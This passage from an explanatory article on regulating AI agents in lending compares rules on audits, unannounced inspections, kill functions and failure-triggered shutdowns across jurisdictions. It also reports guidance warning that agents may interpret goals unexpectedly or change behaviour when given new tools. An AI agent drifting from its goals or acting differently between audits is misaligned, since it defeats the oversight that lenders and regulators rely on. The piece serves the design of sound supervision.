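Two of the draft's suggestions overlap with an audit regime. It suggests that people periodically spot-check the output of generative AI, and that firms respond to test results according to how bad they are. Mild concerns might lead to more tests and closer monitoring, and poor results to an update, a rebuild or retirement. This resembles how factories tighten inspection after rejected batches. However, the draft gives no numbers for either response, and it doesn't suggest making spot-checks hard to predict.

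The board published the final text of its non-binding guidance on October 15, 2026. CNA's *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* reports that the final version is stricter about agents. The board calls more intensive human oversight critical for higher-risk uses and asks firms to set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must seek approval. It also dropped its suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", and now warns that agents don't reason like people and may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. CNA's list of changes doesn't include random audits or a failure count.

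PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) quotes another passage from the final text, on how an agent's actions and abilities can change when it gains new tools or receives new prompts. This gives the lender a good reason to treat a new tool as a major update. An agent that passed last week's audit may behave differently once it can search the web for information about applicants.

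Breeden considers it unrealistic to keep a human in the loop for everything an agent does. Members of the AI Consortium made a similar point in June, and suggested simulated exercises that test how a system responds to unexpected inputs. They also proposed a four-step response for when an AI system stops behaving as expected. The firm would identify the type of failure, look for observable signs of it, gather the minimum evidence needed for a diagnosis and then apply controls that it had chosen in advance. Like a shutdown rule, the last step means that nobody has to invent a response during the crisis. But the members didn't specify which evidence should trigger which control.

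### The rules side by side

In this table, "no" means that the text doesn't require the measure. A supervisor may still have the power to use it.

| Rule | Periodic review | Unannounced inspection | Kill function | Stop triggered by failures | Human oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU trading rules | Yearly, by the firm | No | Yes | Not by failed audits, but too many repeated executions disable the system | Live monitoring, and a person must re-enable a disabled system |
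| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Yearly, by the broker | No | Not by name | No, though controls reject orders above set limits | Surveillance staff receive immediate trade reports |
| US market-wide halts | No | No | Stops the whole market | No, a fall in prices triggers them | No |
| India's rules for brokers and retail algorithms | Audit every six months | No | Yes, for each algorithm | Yes, after one audit with serious deficiencies | The broker is responsible for its algorithms |
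| EU AI Act, credit scoring (from December 2027) | Continuous monitoring | No | Yes | The lender must suspend use if it sees a serious risk | Yes |
| GDPR, Article 22 | No | No | No | No | Usually on the applicant's request |
| US model guidance, SR 26-2 (not binding) | Recommended, at no fixed interval | No | No | No | Expert challenge, but agents are excluded |
| Financial Stability Board's June draft (not binding) | Recommended, according to risk | Spot-checks, with no advice on timing | Suggested | No | Several forms to choose from |

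The table's column on unannounced inspection is empty. Laws require firms to review themselves and leave the timing of outside inspections to supervisors, who rarely publish how they choose their dates. The Basel rules described earlier are the main example in banking of a fixed limit beyond which a firm loses permission to use a model, but they count bad trading days rather than failed audits.

### What a supervisor could already impose

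Supervisors wouldn't need new laws to inspect at random. The SEC can examine a broker's records at any time. British firms must give the FCA access to their premises with or without notice. In the EU, the authorities that enforce the AI Act will be able to make unannounced visits, using powers that already apply to product safety. For most lenders' credit-scoring systems, that authority will be the financial supervisor. Any of these bodies could choose its inspection dates with the daily draw described earlier, provided it had staff ready.

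Supervisors can also stop a system that breaks the law. European data protection authorities can ban a firm from processing personal data, temporarily or permanently. Italy's authority used this power against ChatGPT in March 2023, and OpenAI blocked Italian users for about a month until it made changes. US bank regulators can order a bank to end an unsafe or unsound practice. The Federal Reserve says this power still applies to badly managed models, even though ignoring the new guidance isn't an offence in itself.

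Making the shutdown automatic is legally harder. A US bank that contests an order is normally entitled to a hearing first, and the regulator can skip it only in urgent cases, such as when the practice threatens the bank's solvency. If a supervisor had to hold a hearing after the third failed audit, the automatic rule would lose most of its benefit.

But the bank can agree to the terms in advance. US regulators often settle cases with a consent order, in which a bank accepts specific conditions without a hearing. After a serious failure, such an order could require the lender to accept a 1-in-30 chance of a live test each day and to let its payment bank cut off the agent after three failures. It could also make the 600-file test a condition for restarting. In the UK, the FCA can impose requirements on a firm on its own initiative and can order an independent expert's report at the firm's expense.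 It could therefore probably set up a similar arrangement without the firm's agreement, though the firm could challenge the requirement before a tribunal.

The regulator would still need a definition of a failed audit that survives an objection like Supreme Beef's. Of the three kinds of error in the worked example, only giving a wrong reason for a refusal is clearly against US law. A lender could argue that the other two, breaking its own credit policy and turning down a sound applicant, are matters of business judgement, and that a regulator can't close a business line over them. An order imposed against the lender's wishes would therefore be safest if it counted only legal violations. A consent order could count all three kinds of error, because the lender would have accepted the definition when it signed.
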